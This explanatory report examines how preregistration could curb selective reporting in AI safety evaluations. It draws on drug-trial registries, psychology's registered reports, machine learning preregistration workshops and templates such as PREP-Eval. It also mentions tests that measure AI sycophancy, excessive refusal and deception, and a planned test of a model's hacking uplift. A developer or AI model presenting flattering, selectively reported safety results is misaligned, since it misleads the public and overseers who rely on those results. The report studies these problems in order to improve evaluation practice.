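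Safety studies usually use a separate program to grade a model's answers, and changing that program can change the conclusion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a language model to judge whether responses were refusals. Searching for keywords instead would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. A bug in one rule for reading answers also produced a false gap of 48 percentage points before the author caught it.

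With just three options for each of the seven choices, a developer would have 3^7, or 2,187, specifications to pick from.

### Anchoring in 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro ran a simulation that tested language models for anchoring, a human bias in which a number people have just seen pulls their later estimates towards it. The simulation had 2,430 specifications, one for each combination of nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of introducing the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers.

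Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each model. A score of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and a score of 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchors did. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have selected one model from each of the three families and reported that all three showed human-like anchoring. Including three families would have made the finding look robust, but other selections would have supported the opposite conclusion.

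Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. It is weaker evidence about safety tests, because estimating quantities is a different task from refusing a dangerous request. We can't infer from the range of results how far a refusal rate or a dangerous-capability score would move. Much of the spread may also reflect real differences in how strongly the nine models anchor. Only the choice of outlier rule leaves the models' answers unchanged, so the 2,430 specifications amount to 1,215 different experiments, each analysed in two ways.

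*Safety Under Scaffolding* offers more direct evidence because it varied the choices on actual safety tests, covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, though not scheming or weapons. The overall drop in safety scores with the map-reduce scaffold was significant in all 18 main specifications. Results were much less stable for a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer. This scaffold lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but 74% of the 384 specifications in an exploratory set showed a significant improvement.

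## What registration achieved in medicine and psychology

Drug companies, like AI developers, test their own products and profit from good results. Medicine's main answer to selective reporting has been the public trial registry, which lets outsiders see which studies were started. Outsiders have no such list for AI developers. Most of the evidence on whether registration works comes from drug trials, with some from registered reports in psychology.

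### How trial registration works

A trial's sponsor, the organisation that starts and controls it, creates a public registry entry before the first patient joins. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry and the world's largest, gives each trial a unique number. For example, NCT00969150 is a trial of the antidepressant levomilnacipran with 357 patients. The drug failed to beat a placebo, and the number lets readers match the entry to the paper that reported the failure in 2014.

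The entry describes the trial's purpose, design, locations and eligibility rules. It also lists any secondary outcomes and the primary outcome, which is the measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked, such as deaths from any cause. Sponsors can edit their entries, but the registry keeps the old versions, so readers can see which outcome the sponsor first named. The entry doesn't have to include a full analysis plan, so trial registration is looser than preregistration as defined earlier.

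US law gives most sponsors a year to post their results, starting from the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome. Sponsors submit the results to the registry as tables, whether or not a journal publishes a paper.

### Who enforces it

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, but sponsors were slow to register their trials. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the registration rate rose by 73% in five months that year. The paper adds that many journals that claim to follow the rule still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.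 The rule also can't make a company register a trial it doesn't want to publish.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors to register many trials and to post results. Sponsors could dispute which trials it covered until a regulation that took effect in 2017 settled the question. The law covers most trials of products that the FDA regulates, but not the earliest human studies of a drug or feasibility studies of a device. A sponsor can apply to delay posting results if its product isn't yet on the market.

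*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covered all 4,209 trials that could be identified as due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them and either on time or late for 64%, leaving 1,523 trials without results. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

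DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjusting for differences such as the trial's phase and the sponsor's experience. US government agencies did worst, reporting 31% of their trials on time. An agency has less to gain than a company from hiding a failed drug, so many of the missing results probably reflect neglect. But among overdue trials, those sponsored by companies were more likely to stay unreported. This could mean that companies are good at meeting deadlines and that when they miss one, it is often on purpose, but the study didn't examine what the missing trials had found.

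In April 2026 the FDA said 29.6% of the trials that the law very likely covered had no posted results. That would be an improvement on the 36% without results in 2019, but the two sets of trials may not be comparable. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency didn't disclose the period it examined. The FDA also said it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

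The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine. The FDA still had not collected one by April 2026, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. It had sent 232 preliminary notices in 13 years, and eight formal notices of noncompliance, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*. In July, the enforcement table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page still showed no penalty against any of the eight recipients. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

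The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored a formal one. The agency agreed to list its preliminary notices publicly but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. It had told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that it aimed for voluntary compliance. Its formal notices seem to work. Ocugen, for example, received one over an eye-drug trial that had missed its main goals, and TechTarget reports that the company submitted the results within the 30 days it was given. The FDA could therefore probably get many more trial results by sending more notices, without fining anyone.

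### Antidepressant trials

Researchers can check published antidepressant studies against a complete list, because a company seeking approval for a drug must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA. The FDA also receives the plans before the trials start, so its reviewers know which outcome the company originally chose.

In 2008 Turner and other researchers compared the published record of 12 antidepressants with the FDA's reviews, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The FDA considered about half of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the primary outcome, and journals published all but one of these. Only four of the 37 other trials were published with the FDA's conclusion intact. The remaining 33 were either unpublished or published in papers that conflicted with the FDA's verdict, for instance by putting a favourable secondary result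 first.

The missing and altered results made the drugs look better than they were. Researchers express a drug's advantage over a placebo as an effect size, here the difference between the drug and placebo groups' average depression scores divided by the standard deviation of those scores. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high.

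Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with four newer drugs, which the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Median number of patients per trial | 148 | 440 |
| Negative trials reported as negative | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

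Reporting improved, but more than half of the newer negative trials were still unpublished or misleadingly reported. Six went unpublished. Two trials of desvenlafaxine appeared only in a combined paper that reported a positive result. The paper did not use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out, and the change made the combined result statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues combined the results of the two trials' planned analyses, the effect size was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28.

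Both desvenlafaxine trials had registry numbers, so registration didn't prevent the change of method. But it may have made the trials harder to hide. Turner and colleagues list a registry number for eight of the 15 negative trials, and all eight were published in journals, six of them in papers that agreed with the FDA's conclusion. Of the seven without a number, only one was published. These figures can't establish that registration caused the difference, because five of the seven unregistered trials tested a single drug, vilazodone. The unregistered trials may also date from a time when companies felt less pressure to publish.

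The same problem affects the comparison between older and newer drugs. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but they point out that lawsuits and critical studies had also drawn attention to antidepressants. The newer trials were also three times as large, and large trials may be harder for a company to leave unpublished.

The comparison also covers only how well the drugs worked. In an earlier study, Turner's group found that reports of serious side effects in the older trials were often incomplete and didn't match the FDA's information. The 2022 figures don't measure whether companies became more open about harms, which is the closer parallel to most AI safety studies.

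### Large heart trials

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared trial results from before and after registration arrived, using 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

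Unpublished trials can't easily explain the fall, because the institute's large trials are nearly always published. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier researchers could measure many outcomes and present the best one as the main result. They found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those researchers could have chosen their primary outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

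Kaplan and Irvin also tested some rival explanations. Later trials might have failed more often because they compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share that used a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become much more involved in designing its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change.

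A further difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials in their list received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Most of those 18 probably enrolled patients before registering, although they registered before publishing. Registration at that stage can still stop researchers from switching outcomes after they see the final results, but it is a weaker safeguard than the one the editors later required.

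Very large trials often fail to show a benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. That is well above the 8% rate after 2000, which may partly reflect the treatments the heart institute chose to test.

### Outcome switching in leading journals

Registration lets readers detect outcome switching only if someone compares the paper with the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the full plan from before the trial began if it was public, and with the registry entry otherwise. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change, because the reporting guidelines that all five journals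 were listed as endorsing allow disclosed changes.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial that were not labeled as new.

The 87% figure covers any breach, however small, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't assess whether the breaches changed a trial's conclusions. Some journals were also much more careful than others about primary outcomes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported 27 of 28, but fewer than half of the secondary outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of 27 earlier studies that gives a better idea of how often switching affects the main result. In the typical study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of those studies also checked the effect on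 statistical significance, and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

The team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* published most of its letters after an average delay of 150 days.

Some editors defended the changes. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Researchers do sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, but they should still report the change in the paper. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said that interested readers could compare the plan and the paper. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to do this for each trial, which is more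 than most doctors can spare.

### Registered reports in psychology

Registered reports build that comparison into peer review. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

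Some of this gap may come from the researchers' choice of format. Researchers who expect a null result have more reason to want guaranteed publication than those who expect a striking one. Registered reports may therefore test riskier hypotheses, which would produce fewer positive results even if everyone reported honestly.

A simple calculation shows how much this could explain. If a share t of the hypotheses is true, studies have power w and the significance threshold is 5%, the expected share of positive results is

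t × w + (1 − t) × 0.05

With 80% power, registered reports would produce 44% positive results if 52% of their hypotheses were true. If 90% of the hypotheses in ordinary papers were true, honest reporting would produce 72.5% positive results. The choice of hypotheses would then explain 28.5 points of the 52-point gap, leaving 23.5 points unexplained.

Even if every hypothesis were true, ordinary papers would need 96% power to reach 96% positive results without selective reporting. Scheel and colleagues point out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that the power of psychology studies is notoriously low. Riskier hypotheses could therefore explain why registered reports have so few positive results, but not why ordinary papers have so many. The paper concludes more cautiously that less publication bias or fewer false positives are a plausible part of the explanation.

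The evidence for preregistration without this kind of review is weaker. One comparison of psychology papers found positive results in 64% of those with preregistration, some of which were registered reports, and 79% of those without. Researchers can also depart from a plan without telling readers. A check of psychology experiments against their original questionnaires found that about 40% of the studies left out at least one experimental condition and about 70% left out at least one outcome. Reported effects were about twice as large as unreported ones.

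Researchers could separate the effect of the registered report format from the effect of which hypotheses are chosen by assigning studies to the format at random. They could also reduce the influence of hypothesis choice by comparing similar studies. O'Mahony (2023) took the second approach in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, closely matching registered reports with ordinary papers. She noted that there had been relatively little evidence of whether the format was working as intended.

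### Why registration had force in medicine

Drug trials are hard to hide. The 30 newer antidepressant trials involved 13,747 patients and the doctors who treated them. A sponsor registering a trial after seeing its results would have to conceal months of work by many people, and couldn't cheaply repeat the trial until it got a better result. By contrast, an AI developer could register a quick test after finishing it, and outsiders couldn't tell from the entry.

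Medical editors can also press sponsors and researchers to register trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. Sponsors want papers in leading journals because they help persuade doctors to prescribe a drug, and researchers want them because they advance their careers. Psychology journals have similar power over academics, who need publications. AI developers depend much less on editors because they can publish results in their own system cards.

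The third source of force is the regulator's access to the full data. Companies give the FDA their unpublished trials because they can't sell a new drug without its approval, a much stronger incentive than a fine the agency has never collected. But this access doesn't help the public unless someone publishes what the regulator saw. When the FDA approved vilazodone, its reviewers had the results of seven trials, two positive and five negative. Only the two positive trials appeared in journals, and doctors would have had to read the FDA's review to learn about the other five.

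## What machine learning has tried

Machine learning has no counterpart to the FDA, and its researchers publish mostly at conferences. A few have tried preregistration anyway, in workshops attached to large conferences. The organisers could offer a publication to people who submitted their plans in advance, but could not require anyone to do so.

### Three workshops, 2019 to 2021

*The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) aimed to change what reviewers reward. Machine learning researchers compare their methods on benchmarks, which are shared tests with public scores, and the paper criticised the pressure this puts on authors to "beat the state of the art". Authors leave out failed ideas, and other groups waste time trying them again.

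The first trial was a workshop at a 2019 computer vision conference. Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (*Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*) set a July deadline for papers without experiments, then allowed 11 weeks to run the experiments. Few researchers took part. CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019) lists five papers from the workshop, while VisionBib's bibliography *Journals starting with prer* lists seven.

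Most of the same organisers then ran workshops in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. They called the format preregistration, but it was closer to a registered report.

*Pre-registration in a nutshell* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2021) describes the two stages. Authors first submitted a proposal of up to five pages, with a hypothesis and an experimental protocol but no results. Reviewers judged whether the experiments could adequately prove or disprove the hypothesis. If a proposal was accepted, its authors presented it at the workshop, ran the experiments and could then submit a full paper to the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR). Reviewers then checked that the authors had made a good-faith attempt to complete the proposed experiments.

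The workshop's proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (PMLR, 2020), contain 23 full papers, on subjects from hand-pose estimation to video generation. The workshop probably accepted at least 24 proposals, since eight authors gave talks on theirs and only seven of those titles appear in the proceedings. The missing one was about antagonistic agents in Markov games, a mathematical model of competition. Its authors may have changed the title, but they were also free to drop the project after acceptance, with no penalty except losing a publication.

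The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals and published its proceedings in 2022, with a *Preface* by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues. The organisers thanked about 70 reviewers, which is a lot of labour for ten accepted proposals, though the reviewers presumably also read some that they rejected. Authors waited almost five weeks for a decision, longer than the AI Security Institute allows for its standard tests of a new model.

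In the abstract for NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* (2021), the organisers called the previous year's pilot successful and said they had received a number of requests to repeat it. Popularity with participants is weak evidence that the format reduced selective reporting. The share of papers with negative results would be a better measure. According to NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), the organisers summarised the positive and negative results from earlier years in a talk, but the talk's abstract gives no figures. Even a high share of negative results would be hard to interpret, because everyone who took part had volunteered.

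The 2021 workshop appears to have been the last. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, mention only the 2020 and 2021 editions at NeurIPS and count them among small initiatives that drew few submissions compared with the main conferences. They write that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and propose requiring it.

No major machine learning conference appears to require registration in 2026 either. NeurIPS has a call for reproducibility this year, but that concerns whether other people can obtain a published result, not whether the authors planned it. In her 2026 paper at ICML, another major conference, Vaccaro was still asking conferences to encourage or require registration. At a minimum, she wants them to ask authors whether they preregistered a study and, if not, why.

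### A template for prediction studies

Plain preregistration requires a third party to timestamp the plan, but no reviewers. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) introduces a short template for studies that use data to predict an outcome.

Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit several candidate models to a training set, compare them on a validation set, and measure the best one's performance on a test set. The test score should be unbiased because the test data played no part in fitting or choosing the model. Researchers are supposed to use the test set only once. If they adjust the model after a disappointing score and test it again, the new score is no longer unbiased.

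The template also addresses choices researchers make before they open the test set. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often a social media post will be shared. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100% of the time, but with the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. The first task looks easy because few posts reach ten shares. If only 1% did, a program that always answered "no" would be right 99% of the time. A developer could make a misuse detector look good in the same way, since nearly all requests to a chatbot are harmless.

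Researchers fill in the first half of the template before training any model. They state their question, the outcome they will predict, the data they will use, how they will construct the test set, how they will measure success and which simpler methods they will compare with theirs. Before filling in this half, they may check the data for problems such as missing values, but they may not examine which variables predict the outcome. They fill in the second half after choosing a model and before opening the test set. There they record the final model, how they trained it, any changes to the original plan and whether they have already seen the test data. Completing the template in two stages lets them try many models, as researchers normally do, without guessing in advance which will work best.

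Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the template in 90-minute sessions. The task was to predict depression in teenagers from a survey of American school students. The PhD students could study the training data beforehand, but with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could see how answers were distributed but not how the outcomes related to the other answers.

Several students found it hard to commit to a plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, and another considered two ways of filling in missing values. A third student registered one way of filling in missing values and came to prefer another during training, but kept to the plan because of the template.

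After the exercise, the researchers asked what the students would do if their model scored lower on the test set than they expected. Half described reusing the test data, such as by changing the model's settings and testing again. Unless they reported this fully, their final scores could be misleading. Two of these three students also thought they should be able to keep updating their registration, which would defeat its purpose.

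All but one of the students saw benefits in the template, and four mentioned that it would discourage people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing results. But the study was small and had no comparison group, and the students were answering a hypothetical question about the test set, so we can't infer how much the template would reduce misleading results. The study does suggest that honest researchers can misunderstand registration even after someone explains it, so a company that adopted a template would also have to train its staff.

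One student pointed out that researchers could register one way of splitting the data and then use another, and suggested logging each step with a time stamp. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the study she co-wrote, Jessica Hullman concedes that registration is "still an honor system" and warns against treating it as a stamp of good science. An AI developer could keep time-stamped logs, since its tests run on computers, but outsiders would have to trust the company not to edit or omit any.

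Hofman and colleagues expect their template to help most when new data are hard to get. If a model's test score was too high, a company that uses the model every day will eventually learn this from fresh data. With a chatbot, however, only the company would see those data.

### Places to publish negative results

Some workshops welcome negative results without asking for a study plan in advance. The best-known series is "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), whose organisers want the field to value unexpected negative results and be more open about how research happens. It has outlasted the preregistration workshops. According to ICBINB's *Crack open the research process*, the series met at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 workshop discussed how large general-purpose models fail. It then moved to ICLR, another large conference, for a 2025 workshop on the pitfalls of applied deep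 learning and a 2026 workshop on where large language models need to improve.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also praise a NeurIPS workshop on the science of deep learning that ran a "debunking challenge", in which researchers questioned the field's common beliefs. They still think AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and blame rejections, the time such papers take to write and the few citations they receive.

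These workshops make it easier for a willing researcher to publish a failure, but a company can still wait to see the result before deciding whether to submit a paper. The failures they attract tend to be methods that didn't work as hoped, and publishing these may do a company little harm. A study showing that a company's chatbot harms users would also be welcome, but the lack of a venue was never the main obstacle to publishing it.

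### Whether test sets and released code are enough

Machine learning researchers already have safeguards that psychologists lacked. For example, a held-out test set helps reveal when a model has learned the quirks of its training data. But it doesn't stop researchers from choosing a task or measure that makes their results look good, and it fails if they use it repeatedly. Vaccaro adds that an experiment on a model's behaviour often has no test set to hold out, because the experiment is itself the evaluation.

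A developer that writes 200 prompts to test whether its model deceives people could set half of them aside until it had settled the wording and the scoring rule. That would be good practice, but without a dated record, outsiders would have to take the company's word that it hadn't looked at that half beforehand.

Another safeguard is to release the code, so that other people can easily rerun the experiment. Vaccaro agrees that researchers should do this, and her template includes a question about whether they will. But released code reproduces only the published version of the experiment. It doesn't include the prompts, models and settings that the researchers tried and abandoned, and reviewers with a deadline are unlikely to look for alternatives. Outsiders may not be able to rerun even the published version of a company's study, because the developer may have used private test prompts or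 a model it never released.

### Cheap experiments, arbitrary plans and lost surprises

Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as stand-ins for people, argued in 2023 that registration makes sense for traditional experiments because they are expensive. They wrote that when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be".

Vaccaro replies that experiments that are easy to run need registration more, because researchers can try far more versions to find one that works. She compares them to meta-analyses, which combine the results of published studies. Anyone can reanalyse those studies with very little effort, yet researchers widely endorse registering meta-analyses on PROSPERO, a public registry.

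Vaccaro is right that cheap experiments increase the temptation to search for a favorable result, but researchers can still register a cheap experiment after running it. The endorsement of PROSPERO doesn't show how often people register meta-analyses after doing them. The objection is also much weaker for studies with human participants, such as uplift studies, because these remain slow and expensive.

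Any single registered specification is also somewhat arbitrary. A developer that registers one prompt and one setting has tested only that combination. Vaccaro suggests registering a whole set of models, prompts and settings, along with a rule for combining the results. The rule can matter as much as the set. Suppose a developer tests four styles of prompt and finds violation rates of 1%, 1%, 2% and 16%. The average is 5%, but an attacker would use the fourth style and succeed 16% of the time. A developer that had not decided in advance whether to report the average or the worst case could pick whichever suited it.

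Some researchers worry that registration would discourage surprising discoveries, since nobody can register a behaviour they haven't thought of. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory, and can then test any surprising result in a registered follow-up. One of Hofman's students reached the same conclusion on his own. He worried that he could not have registered some earlier work on how a type of language model behaves, then realised that the work was exploratory and did not need registration.

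Labelling work as exploratory doesn't entirely remove the worry, because journals and conferences may come to treat such work as second-class. That would be a loss for safety research, because a developer that stumbles on an alarming behaviour should report it promptly, whether or not it had preregistered a plan.

### The exchange in language processing

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, have argued about preregistration in the most detail. In 2021 van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed that NLP researchers submit their plans for peer review before running experiments. They wanted to separate confirmatory from exploratory work, stop researchers from searching for a favourable result, get more negative results published and reduce the rush to be first.

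*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) responded with a dialogue in which one invented philosopher, Zeny, supports preregistration and another, Socart, doubts it.

Socart imagines that the Greek physician Hippocrates has two hypotheses, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of reason. Hippocrates looks at some wounded soldiers, sees that only the second hypothesis fits, and registers that one. The registry then contains the successful prediction but not the failed one. Zeny replies that Hippocrates should register before collecting data. Socart says this is often impossible in NLP because most researchers reuse existing datasets and may already know what is in them.

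AI developers are better placed to register a plan before seeing the data, because the data in a safety test are the model's answers and a developer can register its plan before the model exists. Earlier models and versions saved during training will give the developer some idea of what to expect, but it can't have seen the final model's results.

Socart also argues that negative results are rare in NLP partly because they are hard to establish. A researcher can show that a technique can help by finding one setting in which it does, but showing that it doesn't help would require trying every reasonable version on every relevant dataset. A reviewer who asks for more evidence from a negative paper may therefore be fair rather than biased. Zeny accepts that registration wouldn't make negative results easier to establish, and claims only that reviewers who judge a plan can't hold its results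 against it.

A company testing its model for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find none, but the absence of a capability is hard to establish. Socart's argument therefore supports demanding more evidence when the company reports that result. A registered plan could help by stating, before the results are known, how hard the testers will try to elicit the capability.

Some of Socart's other objections concern competition and pride. A researcher could register an idea just to claim it, discouraging others from trying it, and never do the work. Making plans public might also expose a small team's idea to a richer laboratory. Keeping plans hidden until publication would prevent that, but rivals might then duplicate each other's work. Duplication would be welcome in safety tests, because a second team could check the first team's result.

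Socart also suspects that researchers who have publicly defended a hypothesis will try harder to make the results fit it. This could happen, but Søgaard and colleagues offer no data on how often it does, and the low share of positive results in psychology's registered reports is some evidence against it.

Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only for confirmatory research in areas where society can tolerate little risk, such as software that supports medical or legal decisions. Reviewers could reject an unregistered paper of this kind unless its authors relabelled it as exploratory. Søgaard and colleagues argue that in most other NLP research, a false result wastes some computing and working time, and other researchers can correct it quickly because the field shares its papers and data openly.

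Company safety studies fit the proposal's description of research that should be registered. A falsely reassuring result could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, and outsiders can't quickly correct a study if they lack access to the model and the tests. But the proposal relies on reviewers' power to reject papers, which doesn't extend to system cards. Its exception for exploratory work would also need a limit, or a company could call a study exploratory and still cite it as proof that its model was safe to release.

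## What a registered plan for an AI safety evaluation contains

Carro and colleagues wrote PREP-Eval for anyone who tests an AI system, including a company that tests its own. Machine learning researchers had built their preregistration workshops and templates for academic papers. PREP-Eval is based on CRISP-DM, a late-1990s guide to data-mining projects, and adds two registrations. Evaluators register a plan before they collect data (step 3.2) and a final report at the end (step 6.4).

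### PREP-Eval, phase by phase

In phase 1, evaluators write down why they are running the test and what would count as success. Carro and colleagues keep the purpose separate from the technical objectives, because many evaluators start with what to measure and never clearly state what they want to know. In their face recognition example, the purpose is to find out whether a new technique works better than the existing one. The objectives list the accuracy measures, the racial, gender and age groups to compare, and conditions such as lighting. Evaluators also record their budget, their deadlines and any expectations that might bias the design. A company's record of this phase could reveal a lot, since a team told to confirm that a model is ready for release may design an easier test than one told to find its weaknesses.

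In phase 2, evaluators list the available methods, choose among them and explain why. A benchmark's popularity alone is not a good enough reason. They specify how they will analyse the results and the main quantity they will estimate. For red teaming, Carro and colleagues recommend estimating risk from how likely problems are and how much harm they could do, rather than trying to find as many problems as possible.

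Phase 3 is the project plan. The team circulates a draft, agrees on a final version and deposits everything it has written so far in a time-stamped repository, leaving out sensitive details. The team can make the deposit public or share it only with a review board or another trusted outsider.

Evaluators run pilots in phase 4, after registration, and document any changes they make as a result. They then collect the full data. If a company follows this order, readers of its records can see how the pilots altered the test.

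In Phase 5, evaluators look through the data before running the planned analysis, and may then revise the analysis and set rules for excluding data. They have to record their reasons, but a company could easily write a plausible reason for excluding its worst results. Readers would be better protected if evaluators also had to report the results of the originally planned analysis.

In phase 6, evaluators draw conclusions, decide on next steps such as further training or deployment, and choose where to publish. They then write a final report that explains every departure from the plan and upload it to the registry. Carro and colleagues treat public release of this report as optional, so a company could follow the whole protocol in private unless it had separately committed to publish.

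Carro and colleagues don't cover how a company should use a result to decide whether to release a model, because that depends on how the model is used. A 1% error rate may be acceptable in an image classifier but catastrophic in a self-driving car. They also haven't settled who would receive the registrations, or how to handle trade secrets and hazardous information. They wrote the protocol particularly with small and medium-sized teams in mind, and acknowledge that it may not cover everything a large developer does with a new model. Uplift studies may need a different protocol, drawn from psychology and the social sciences.

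### The fields in Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro's template, written for experiments on the behaviour of AI agents, is more exact about the model and its instructions. Researchers give the model's full dated identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". If they use the model over the internet, they add the date of access, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. If they have a copy of the model, they record a digital fingerprint of the file. A developer could record a fingerprint of its own model, and an auditor could then check that the company had released the model it tested.

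Researchers also copy every prompt into the plan word for word, including background instructions and worked examples. They record the settings that control randomness and the limits on answer length, waiting time and retries.

The pilot history covers how many versions of the prompt the researchers tried, which models they tested during development and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. A developer that tested its prompts on six earlier versions of a model would have to list all six.

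Exclusion rules state how researchers will handle unreadable answers, refusals and answers blocked by a filter. Vaccaro has researchers set these rules before collecting data, which closes the gap in phase 5 of PREP-Eval. If another language model grades the answers, researchers also register its version and instructions, and what they will do when graders disagree.

For confirmatory work, researchers name the main outcome, the analysis and the rule for interpreting the result. They can plan to report an estimate with a margin of error instead of testing for statistical significance. This suits safety tests because most of them measure how often something happens.

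Researchers may not know enough to fix every detail at the start, so Vaccaro allows staged decision rules, which let them adapt a test to early results only in ways they have already written down. In her example, a pilot test may turn out too hard or too easy, so researchers could register that they will give the model 500 more tokens (word fragments) of context if it scores below 20%, and use harder questions from a backup set if it scores above 90%.

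Finally, researchers confirm that they haven't begun collecting data. Vaccaro admits that this doesn't guarantee honesty. But a company that registered a finished study would have to make a false statement, which a former employee could expose.

### Who recommends registration

The UK's AI Security Institute described a form of preregistration it uses in 2024. Its staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they set up the model for testing. The plan covers the risk in question, the tasks, the scoring, the analysis and the headline claims they expect to make. It also includes guidelines for elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities), but not the final prompts, tools or settings, which staff work out once they have access to the model.

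The institute makes these plans because its testers often have little time before a release. They want to do as much work as possible in advance and leave time for research directors and outside advisers to check it. The institute doesn't mention selective reporting or a public deposit in this context. The plans may well improve its tests, but outsiders can't use them to check its reports.

Carro and colleagues cite two further recommendations from 2025. Paskov and colleagues call preregistration a gold standard in designing evaluations of general-purpose models, and McCaslin and colleagues propose something similar for chemical and biological benchmarks. Carro and colleagues complain that both groups and the institute give little detail on how to preregister.

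Developers don't have to follow any of this advice. Carro and colleagues name no company that routinely registers its safety tests, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* describes the practice as almost non-existent. A company might write dated plans for internal use without announcing them, but that wouldn't help readers of its system cards.

### A worked plan

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model could help someone without hacking skills break into a company's computers. The developer builds 200 simulated company networks, each with a hidden flag for the model to find, and 30 more for practice.

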